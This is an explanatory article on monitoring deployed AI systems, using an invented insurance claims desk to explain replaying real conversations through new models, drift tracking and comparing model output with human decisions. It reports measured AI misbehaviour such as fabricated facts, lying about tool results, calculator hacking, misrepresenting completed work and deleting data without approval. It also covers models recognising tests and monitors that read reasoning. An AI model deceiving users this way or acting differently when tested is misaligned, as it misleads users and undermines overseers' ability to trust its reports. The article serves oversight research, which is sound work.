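# Monitoring AI systems in production: replaying real cases, tracking drift and comparing model output with human decisions

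## What production monitoring measures and why benchmark scores are not enough

Production monitoring measures an AI system on the work it actually receives, rather than on a prepared set of test cases. Organisations use it to check that a system in service still performs as intended, and to decide whether a new model should take over work that people or an older model now do. The practice grew out of software operations, where engineers watch for crashes, delays and error messages. Those signals are not enough for an AI system, because the quality of its answers can decline while it stays online and returns well-formed output, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out.

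We use an invented example throughout. An insurer's claims desk decides 10,000 claims a month. People make all the decisions, approving 9,000 claims (90%) and refusing 1,000. A supplier offers a language model that reads a claim with its documents and approves or refuses it. The managers want to give the model some of the claims. They have its benchmark score, which is its result on a fixed set of test cases with known answers. They want to know how many wrong decisions to expect each month.

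The 10,000 claims are the desk's production traffic, the real cases that a deployed system receives. The model on offer is the candidate model. To score any decision, the insurer needs a label, which is the correct answer or later outcome to compare it with. The label could come from a senior assessor's review or from a fraud finding months later. The original clerk's decision is the easiest label to get, but it is doubtful because clerks make mistakes. Refused claims are harder to label. Fraud may come to light after the insurer has paid, but a wrongful refusal usually surfaces only if the customer appeals. Statisticians speak of selective labels when outcomes are known only for the cases that people decided a certain way.

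The grader is the person or other model that judges whether an output is acceptable. Prevalence is the share of cases in which a given error or behaviour occurs, so 300 wrong payments in 10,000 claims is a prevalence of 3%.

The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of model. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems that scores a model's code with automated tests. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written code changes as if deciding whether to accept them. According to The Decoder's summary, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. Maintainers are noisy graders too. They approved 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and METR scaled its scores to that baseline.

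### Where a benchmark score and live performance part

Suppose the insurer sorts its claims into types. If pₖ is the share of traffic that belongs to type *k*, and eₖ is the model's error rate on that type, then

live error rate = Σ pₖeₖ

A benchmark score is the same sum, computed with the benchmark's own shares, qₖ, and with error rates observed under test conditions. The two results agree when both the shares and the error rates match, or when the mismatches happen to cancel. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), lists three reasons why evaluations before release can mislead, and each affects a specific part of the sum.

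Narrow coverage means that qₖ is zero for some type that does occur. Suppose 3% of the desk's claims concern travel and the benchmark contains none. A model that gets 40% of travel claims wrong will make 120 bad decisions a month, but its score will be the same as if it made none. Adding travel claims to the benchmark in the right proportion would lower the average by only 1.2 percentage points. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term *distributional concealment* for averages like this, which hide failures in particular groups or settings. The remedy is to report the score for each type separately.

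Benchmarks can also be unrepresentative because they contain cases in different proportions from production. Benchmark builders often choose cases that are difficult or that an earlier model failed on, and sometimes cases that were easy to obtain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 27% of benchmarks rely at least partly on convenience sampling. The difference in proportions can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A errs on 2% of the claims that deserve approval and 30% of those that deserve refusal, while model B errs on 10% and 15%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, A has an error rate of 16% and B one of 12.5%, so B looks better. On the desk's traffic, assuming its 90% approval rate is correct, A makes 480 wrong decisions a month and B makes 1,050. A's errors include 300 wrong payments against B's 150, so an insurer that fears fraud far more than complaints might still choose B,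 but the benchmark score doesn't show this trade-off.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects eₖ itself. A test claim may have a made-up name, a round sum and a tidy story, and a model that picks up on these cues may take more care than it would with a real claim. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classed traditional evaluations as tests almost every time, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. A high recognition rate doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, which is harder to measure.

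There is fairly good evidence of how common these faults are. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that nearly every paper had weaknesses in at least one area that affects whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that benchmarks tend to keep to tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to the test. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and research planning, and applied the standard it expects of staff. The two leading models averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index. Planning a research project is very different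 from approving a claim for a cracked windscreen, so an insurer cannot use the 65% as an estimate of how well a model would handle its claims. The results are still a reason not to assume that a top-ranked model will meet the insurer's standard.

Benchmarks still have a clear advantage for testing rare errors. An error that affects one claim in 100,000 will reach the desk about once in ten months, but a test author can write fifty such claims in an afternoon. OpenAI therefore keeps targeted evaluations for rare and severe failures, and uses real traffic to estimate how often common ones occur.

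Time adds a further problem, since even a benchmark that matched the desk's traffic in January may not match it in June. Three different things can move, and it pays to keep them apart:

- Input drift is a change in the mix of incoming cases. A storm triples the number of roof claims, and the shares pₖ shift.
- Concept drift is a change in which answer is correct for the same case. A court rules that a standard policy covers flood damage from blocked drains, so refusals that were right last month are wrong now.
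- Behaviour change is a change in what the system answers to the same input, for instance after the supplier updates the model or a colleague rewrites its instructions.

Concept drift affects eₖ by changing the correct answer, while behaviour change affects it by changing the model's answer. A rise in the measured error rate could come from any of the three kinds of change, or from chance. Language models' answers also vary between runs on identical input, so one changed answer does not establish a behaviour change.

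### What the insurer has to log

Monitoring depends on records that somebody decided to keep before knowing how they would be used. For each claim, the desk needs the input (the form and attachments as they arrived) and the context (the policy wording, earlier letters, standing instructions and anything else the model was given). Detecting input drift requires only the inputs. Case replay, which gives a candidate model recorded real cases and examines what it does with them, also requires the context. When the record is a conversation, the prefix is the part that stays fixed, up to the point where the candidate model answers.

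Recording the model and prompt versions lets an analyst check whether a jump in refusals began on the day of an update. Tool results, such as what the policy database returned to the model, matter for replay because repeating a January claim's query in June returns the policy's June status. Graders examine a sample of outputs to estimate an error rate. Analysts compare outputs across versions to find behaviour change, and with a clerk's decisions to find divergences, which are cases that the model and the clerk decide differently. If the model gives a confidence, the log should hold it beside the output, since checking calibration (whether outputs given 95% confidence are right 95% of the time) requires both, as well as labels.

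The record of a human decision should note whether the clerk had already seen the model's recommendation, because seeing it can sway the decision. When the model recommends approval and the clerk refuses the claim, the result is an override if the clerk had seen the recommendation and a divergence if not. The eventual outcome, such as an appeal, a repayment or a fraud finding, comes last and is often recorded in another department's files. It provides the best labels for measuring error rates, calibration and concept drift, provided someone can match it to the right claim. Naveed and colleagues recommend shared identifiers that follow a request through every model call and tool call to its downstream result. A claim number could serve this purpose if every system stored it.

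Privacy rules then remove some of this. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and software removed account identifiers and identifying details before any analysis. They also excluded temporary chats, business customers' traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. They say their estimates best represent the conversations that remained. The same filters would hurt the claims desk more. A photograph or a repair invoice often decides a claim, and without names and addresses nobody can spot a household claiming twice for one television. Customers who withhold consent may also file different claims from those who give it, and if so, a larger sample of consenting customers would not remove the bias.

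Removing names may not fully protect people, since timestamps and details of activity can be enough to identify a user. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among many difficulties.

### What practitioners monitor now

The work of Rao and colleagues, also known as NIST AI 800-4, came out in March 2026 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and a larger one with 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. Alongside these it ran a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the statements from both into six categories of monitoring:

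- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

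A rise in wrongly refused claims at the claims desk would count as a functionality problem. If clerks stopped reading the claims because the model was usually right, that would be a human factors problem. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature.

Participants' complaints about functionality were basic. They lacked reliable ground-truth labels for checking live output, because labels arrive late, cost too much or never come. They also had no settled baselines or thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. Drift was hard to detect, and one attendee asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" On the operational side, logs were scattered across many machines and services and were hard to join. This evidence comes from discussion notes, so it shows what specialists find difficult but not how often monitoring fails for these reasons.

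A November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources on monitoring in production, 39 of them websites of monitoring tools. The properties monitored most often are operational performance (speed, cost, errors), drift in inputs, safety, and drift in outputs. Only two sources describe monitoring concept drift. The imbalance makes sense because labels are scarce, and a computer can compare this month's inputs with last month's without them. With this kind of monitoring, the insurer would get an alert when the storm came but not after the court ruling.

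Software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people choose the metrics and investigate the alarms. The most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources, is tracing a fault to its origin. Part of the reason is that nobody watches the whole system. No source covers all five layers the review identifies: data preparation, the model, any agent built on it, the servers, and the business process that uses the output.

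Evidence that monitoring works is thin. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. A vendor's website is also weak evidence of how customers use the product, so the review is a better guide to what is available than to daily practice. An insurer choosing a dashboard would be sensible to test the monitor as well, by feeding it claims with known errors and counting how many it catches.

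The methods below differ in how much of the log they need, and some can start long before the first reliable label arrives.

| Method | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case replay | Recorded inputs, context and tool results; a grader | What would the candidate model have done with last month's claims? |
| Shadow mode (running a model on live cases while recording but not using its output) | A live feed of claims; output hidden from clerks | What does the model do with today's claims? |
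| Comparison with human decisions | Both decisions on the same claim; a note of who saw what | Where do model and clerk diverge, and which of them is right? |
| Graded samples | A random sample of outputs; a grader of known accuracy | How often is the system wrong? |
| Input drift detection | Inputs from now and from a reference period | Has the mix of claims changed? |
| Behaviour-change detection | A fixed set of claims to run repeatedly; version records | Does the system still answer the same claim the same way? |
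| Confidence tracking | Stated confidence; labels | Is the model right as often as its confidence implies? |

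## Replaying recorded conversations through a new model

Case replay lets the insurer test the candidate model on last month's claims before the model decides a live one. Those claims are closed, so a bad answer harms no customer. The best-documented use of the method is at OpenAI, which replays ChatGPT conversations through new models before release and calls this deployment simulation. The work goes back to a December 2025 post on its alignment blog, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll. All three worked on Williams and colleagues' larger study of June 2026, which used slightly refined versions of the post's categories of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts or claiming to have done work that the model has not done.

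The procedure runs as follows:

1. Analysts draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in service. For each one they keep the prefix, which ends with that message, and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer, under conditions as close to production as the analysts can make them.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
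4. The analysts add any new kind to their list, write a grading prompt for each kind and then freeze the prompts.
5. The share of new answers that a grader flags becomes the forecast of how often the behaviour will occur after release.
6. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the analysts compare the result with the forecast.

At the claims desk, a prefix would be the claim file as it stood when the clerk decided. Later material, including the decision and any appeal, must be removed, or the candidate model will have information the clerk lacked. Freezing the graders matters because a stricter grader in the last step would flag more errors even if the model behaved exactly as forecast.

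### How to score a forecast

Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the share of answers that show a given misbehaviour when a candidate model X answers prefixes from conversations recorded with model Y. They write r(X) for the same share once X is in service. For example, r(5.4→5.2) is the share when GPT-5.4 answers messages that people sent to GPT-5.2, and they use it to forecast r(5.4).

Their main measure of accuracy is the symmetric multiplicative error:

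error = max( r(X→Y) / r(X), r(X) / r(X→Y) )

Suppose the insurer expects 200 wrong decisions a month based on its replay, and the model then makes 300. The forecast error is 300/200, or 1.5×. It would also be 1.5× if the insurer had expected 300 and the model had made 200. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×.

A ratio can be zero or undefined when a count is zero, so the researchers calculate each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flagged answers among N. If graders flag nothing in 1,000 replayed claims, the rate is about 0.05% instead of zero.

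The measure is the ratio between the forecast and observed rates, so a rare behaviour can produce a large error even when the absolute gap is small. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for fabricated facts was 127.2 per 100,000 answers and the observed rate was 322.3, an error of 2.5×. The forecast for a behaviour called calculator hacking was 1.7 and the observed rate was 35.2, an error of 21×, although the absolute gap was much smaller. A developer worried about an unexpected harm will care about the ratio, but an insurer that pays for each mistake also needs the absolute count.

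### What the forecasts got right

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven covered disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading. The team finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

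The paper compares replay with two simpler forecasting methods. The first assumes that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already reports results on this set at each release, and it covers nine of the content categories.

Replay was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three model changes, 13 of the comparable rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of these and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where its score was zero every time and so predicted no direction. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight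 times and Challenging Prompts nine.

Scoring only the large changes relies on information a manager doesn't have before release, when only the forecast size of each change is known. Sorting the same published rates by forecast size gives a similar result. Of the 12 changes that replay put at 1.5× or more, ten went in the predicted direction. The predicted sizes were less reliable. Replay predicted that self-harm content would fall by 82% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 answers, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

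Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any method that can tell common misbehaviours from rare ones will score well on this measure, because the categories range from about one to several hundred cases per 100,000 answers. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error is more informative than the correlation. OpenAI puts the median at 1.5×, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

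### Where the forecasts failed

The main hypothesis that Williams and colleagues registered for GPT-5.4 was that replay would beat the assumption that nothing changes. The results did not support it. The team scored each forecast rate p against the K flagged answers among N real ones:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the real count was less surprising under the forecast. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. In a test that flipped the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination, 66% of the combinations favoured replay at least as much as the real data did (p = 0.66).

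This score weights common behaviours heavily. A forecast of half the true rate costs about 100 times as much for a behaviour seen 300 times per 100,000 answers as for one seen three times. A few categories therefore decided the test. These six had the largest effect, with rates per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
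|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.01× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |

Without the fabricated facts category, the average would have favoured replay. A transcription error in that category also put the registered GPT-5.2 rate at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.20. Because the result depends so heavily on one category, the test is weak evidence in either direction, but it gives no reason to prefer replay when a new model behaves much like the old one. Assuming no change gave the smaller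 error in six of the nine categories where rates changed by less than 1.5×, while replay did better in eight of the 11 where they changed more.

Williams and colleagues registered their first replay forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts beat the Challenging Prompts estimates in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in how it had calculated those estimates. Correcting it made the estimates more accurate, and the replay forecasts then beat them in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Because the correction came after the outcomes were known, Williams and colleagues advise against calling the result confirmatory. Only the March forecasts predate the release, and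 they did not beat either rival method at the usual 5% threshold.

Replay's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was for a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the behaviour became about three times as common. At the claims desk's volume of 10,000 cases a month, the forecast rate would mean one instance every six months, and the observed rate would mean three or four a month.

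The strongest evidence for the method came from lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. Replay predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. Both behaviours involve tools, and before release a manager would have had little basis for trusting one forecast over the other. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted rise is real or caused by the replay itself.

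The audit for new misbehaviour has a better but short record. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have exposed it before release. They ran this check after the release, on one fairly common behaviour, and describe it as limited evidence. For GPT-5.4, they registered a prediction that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers. Their audit of its real traffic found no new type, which is consistent with that prediction.

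### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can miss because the replay conditions differ from production, which the researchers call environment fidelity error. It can also miss because people bring different conversations to the new model, which they call prefix fidelity error. Once GPT-5.4 was in service, they could separate the two by replaying its own conversations through it:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ]

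The left side is the full forecast error before it is made symmetric. The ratio r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) keeps the model and the replay software the same and changes only the source of the conversations. Both rates in r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) use conversations from the same model's traffic, so this ratio reflects the difference between replay and production, plus sampling noise.

The two errors can cancel. Suppose the insurer forecasts a 2% error rate from old claims, gets 4% when it replays the claims the model later handled, and finds 2% in live work. The forecast matches the live rate only because using old claims halved the estimate and the replay software doubled it. The errors may not cancel in the next forecast.

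For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5× with a perfect replay environment. They suspect that the main fault was software that generated answers differently from the production system, and they have since fixed it. Tool results are harder to reproduce because they depend on files and web pages that change, and OpenAI has begun using another model to simulate them. The insurer could introduce an environment error by replaying claims with compressed photographs or without the standing instructions that the live system uses.

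The period from which conversations are drawn also matters. The typical category's rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than it did between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have worked better. An insurer would have to weigh that against seasonality, since October claims include few burst pipes.

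### How OpenAI has used the method since

OpenAI's system cards show the method starting to be used in practice, with some difficulty. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a replay of GPT-5.4 conversations and describes the process as experimental, with sometimes significant biases. It also notes that removing identifying details to protect privacy may have caused false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly to different degrees for the two models.

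By July, the company had changed its approach. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the forecast change for the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from comparing one replay with another:

forecast change = r(5.6→5.5) / r(5.5→5.5)

If the replay software doubles the rate for both models, the doubling cancels, but a fault that affects only the newer model still distorts the comparison. The card also compares r(5.5→5.5) with GPT-5.5's real rates, which tests the replay environment before the new model is released. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. The claims desk has no exact equivalent, because people currently make its decisions. It could ask clerks to decide a few hundred old claims again, which would at least show how much decisions vary when the claim is the same.

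Replay predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that misrepresenting completed work would fall by about 30%. OpenAI treated a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories, so up to one unchanged category in ten could appear to have changed. More seriously, OpenAI could not fairly carry out the last step of the procedure, checking the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, because it had altered its replay software so much since April. An insurer that improves its replay every few months will face the same problem unless it keeps the old version running long enough to check that version's forecasts.

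The method is not yet routine for every release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on deployment simulation. It reports a worse score on self-harm in deliberately difficult simulated conversations, but experiments with live users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

### What one replayed answer leaves out

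Replay keeps the user's messages fixed, although a real user's messages would depend on the model's replies. If the candidate model asks for a second photograph of a damaged ceiling where the clerk paid at once, the file contains no second photograph, and the replay has to stop. Replay also cannot detect misbehaviour that builds up over several exchanges with the new model. In a long prefix, the old model wrote the earlier answers, so the candidate is continuing a conversation that it might have steered elsewhere. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they did not test every kind of conversation.

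People also change what they bring to a model as they learn what it can do. A more capable model may attract harder requests, and a model that refuses less may attract people whom the old one turned away. At the claims desk, repair shops might discover that the model rarely questions invoices below a certain sum and start splitting their bills. Replaying last year's claims would not reveal this problem, however many were replayed, because the shops would start splitting bills only after the model took over.

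The study's estimate of prefix error captures some of this adaptation because it compares conversations from before and after the release. But the GPT-5.4 sample covered only the second and third weeks after release, and the models were closely related. The researchers warn against assuming the results would hold for a model with substantially new abilities.

Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The claims desk would need 20 months to receive 200,000 claims.

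### Whether the model can tell it is a replay

Prefixes from real conversations should remove many of the cues that give tests away. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer its own recorded conversations again. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read complete conversations and classed each as real use or a test. They classed 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 99–100% of traditional evaluations. The giveaways in traditional tests were mostly matters of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Real conversations mistaken for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

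A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 26.8% in a set of evaluations designed to elicit scheming. It is unclear why the rate was lower in replays than in real conversations. One reader who replied to the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggested that tool errors and other surprises prompt such thoughts, which could explain the difference if replays contained fewer of them.

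The experiment used the same model for the original conversations and the replay, whereas a real forecast puts a new model into an old model's conversations. The new model might notice that the earlier answers are not in its own style. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring because they did replay one model's conversations through another. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would mention being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the observed rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

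### Whether outsiders can do it with public data

Only the developer holds the private conversations, so regulators and independent researchers must rely on its account. A possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with real traffic. The average error was 2.44×, against 1.75× with OpenAI's recent private data. Predictions based on the WildChat replays of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

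A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extends the test to five models and reports a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat and production rates. Individual predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to set a limit on an acceptable error rate. Replaying the old conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations were originally with models that predate the behaviour.

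Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether it meant to deceive. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but the error for one such behaviour, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled. This is probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

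Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is odd because Petri's invented scenarios target serious misconduct, while WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI models. Using a different OpenAI model as the grader barely changed the order, but both graders could have the same bias.

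WildChat was weakest on the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. These categories include lying about tools, calculator hacking and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for them than for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their 3.6× average for misaligned behaviour, and a few extreme errors may have inflated it. However, their likelihood-based score was also significantly worse for these categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resemble a task in which a model searches files, runs commands and reports back.

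## Replaying tasks in which the model uses tools

Suppose the insurer uses an AI agent to handle burst-pipe claims, and the supplier now offers a newer version. The agent can search the policy database, ask customers and tradespeople for documents, and issue payments. On one January claim, the old agent looked up the policy, opened the plumber's invoice and paid. In the replay, the newer version takes the same first two steps, then asks the plumber for a report on the cause of the leak. Nobody requested that report in January, so the log contains no reply.

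The analysts could stop the replay there, but they would lose the claims that the two models handle differently. They could return an error, but that might cause the candidate to refuse a claim it would otherwise have paid. They could also write a report themselves, but the candidate's decision would then depend on what they wrote.

Long tasks make the problem worse. If the candidate makes the same call as the old model with probability *q* at each step, independently of the other steps, the log covers a whole task of *n* calls with probability *qⁿ*. When *q* is 0.98, this probability is 82% for a task of ten calls and less than 2% for one of 200. Williams and colleagues, who also tested replay on coding agents, note that a typical agent's run can involve hundreds of calls.

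The outside world will also have changed since January, and the agent changes it further as it works. If the candidate puts a hold on a payment, its next database search should show that hold, but the records from January don't include it.

Connecting the candidate to the live systems would solve these problems, but the evaluation could then cause the harm that the analysts wanted to forecast. The candidate might pay a closed claim a second time, or write to a customer about a leak that a plumber fixed months ago. Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not keep it away from live systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

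### Simulating the tools

Williams and colleagues use a second language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate model calls a tool, the simulator returns a prediction of what the tool would have returned, and the candidate continues. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They chose the runs at random from those where the full state of the code had survived, so the sample may under-represent tasks that depended on systems nobody could reconstruct.

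A simulator that sees only the call has to invent most of its reply. The researchers therefore gave it four aids, each of which has a possible counterpart at the claims desk:

| Aid | Use in a coding task | Possible counterpart at the claims desk |
|---|---|---|
| The original trajectory (the full record of the old run) | The same call gets the same result, and a similar call gets a plausible variation | The January policy search returns its January result |
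| A time-matched codebase | The simulator runs the candidate's commands on a copy of the code as it then stood | A copy of the claims database from the day of the decision |
| A database of past tool calls and responses | Shows what a particular tool's responses usually look like | Plumbers' reports from other claims |
| Read-only network access | The simulator can look things up on real services without changing them | Weather records for the week of the leak |

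The original trajectory also lets the simulator reproduce failures, such as a service that timed out. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a candidate whose tools always worked would look safer than it is. The trajectory becomes less useful as the candidate departs from the old run, which is when the simulator needs it most. The copy of the codebase remains useful then, because the simulator can run a command that the old model never tried and return the actual result, as long as the command doesn't depend on a network or another outside system.

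The database of past responses is the most useful aid for simulating the missing plumber's report. It would help make the report convincing, but it wouldn't show why this pipe burst. Suppose the simulated report gives the cause as years of corrosion, which the policy excludes. The candidate refuses the claim, and a grader marks the refusal wrong because the real claim is labelled "approve", even though the refusal was correct on the evidence the candidate had. When the simulator has to invent evidence, replay is therefore a better test of conduct, such as whether the agent makes payments without authority, than of whether it decides claims correctly.

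### Whether the simulated runs look real

To test the simulator, Williams and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5.4 had done and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn with simulated tools. They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions in random order and asked it to pick the real one. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated version half the time. It picked the simulated version in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and in 49.5% with all four aids. Each aid they tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

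A simple model makes these percentages easier to interpret. Suppose the judge recognises a share *f* of the simulated runs with certainty and guesses on the rest. It then picks the simulated run with probability

w = (1 − f) / 2, so f = 1 − 2w

Under this model, the aids reduced the share of recognisable runs from 77% to 1%. Real judgements are less clear-cut, but the formula shows that even with a win rate a little below 50%, a fair number of runs can still be obviously fake.

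A poor judge would also produce a result near 50%, but this judge was right 88% of the time when the simulator had no aids, so it could at least detect crude fakes. A more serious concern is that the team used agents to improve the simulator's and the judge's prompts alternately over eight rounds. A simulator tuned to fool one judge may still make mistakes that a different judge would notice.

The researchers also checked whether simulated tools changed how often a model misbehaves, which matters more for forecasting than whether a run looks real. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal work.

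### What the replay found for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, each involving at least one tool call. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new final turn for every task, using the production version of the Codex software. A language model again simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. An automated monitor then rated the severity of each turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Severity 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor did not assign it to any turn from either model.

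| Result on the same 54,218 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Runs whose written reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Astra had 53% fewer serious flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Running both models on the same tasks removes differences in workload and, as in the GPT-5.6 replays, cancels faults common to both. The monitor judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, so the comparison also depends on that reasoning being equally readable for both models.

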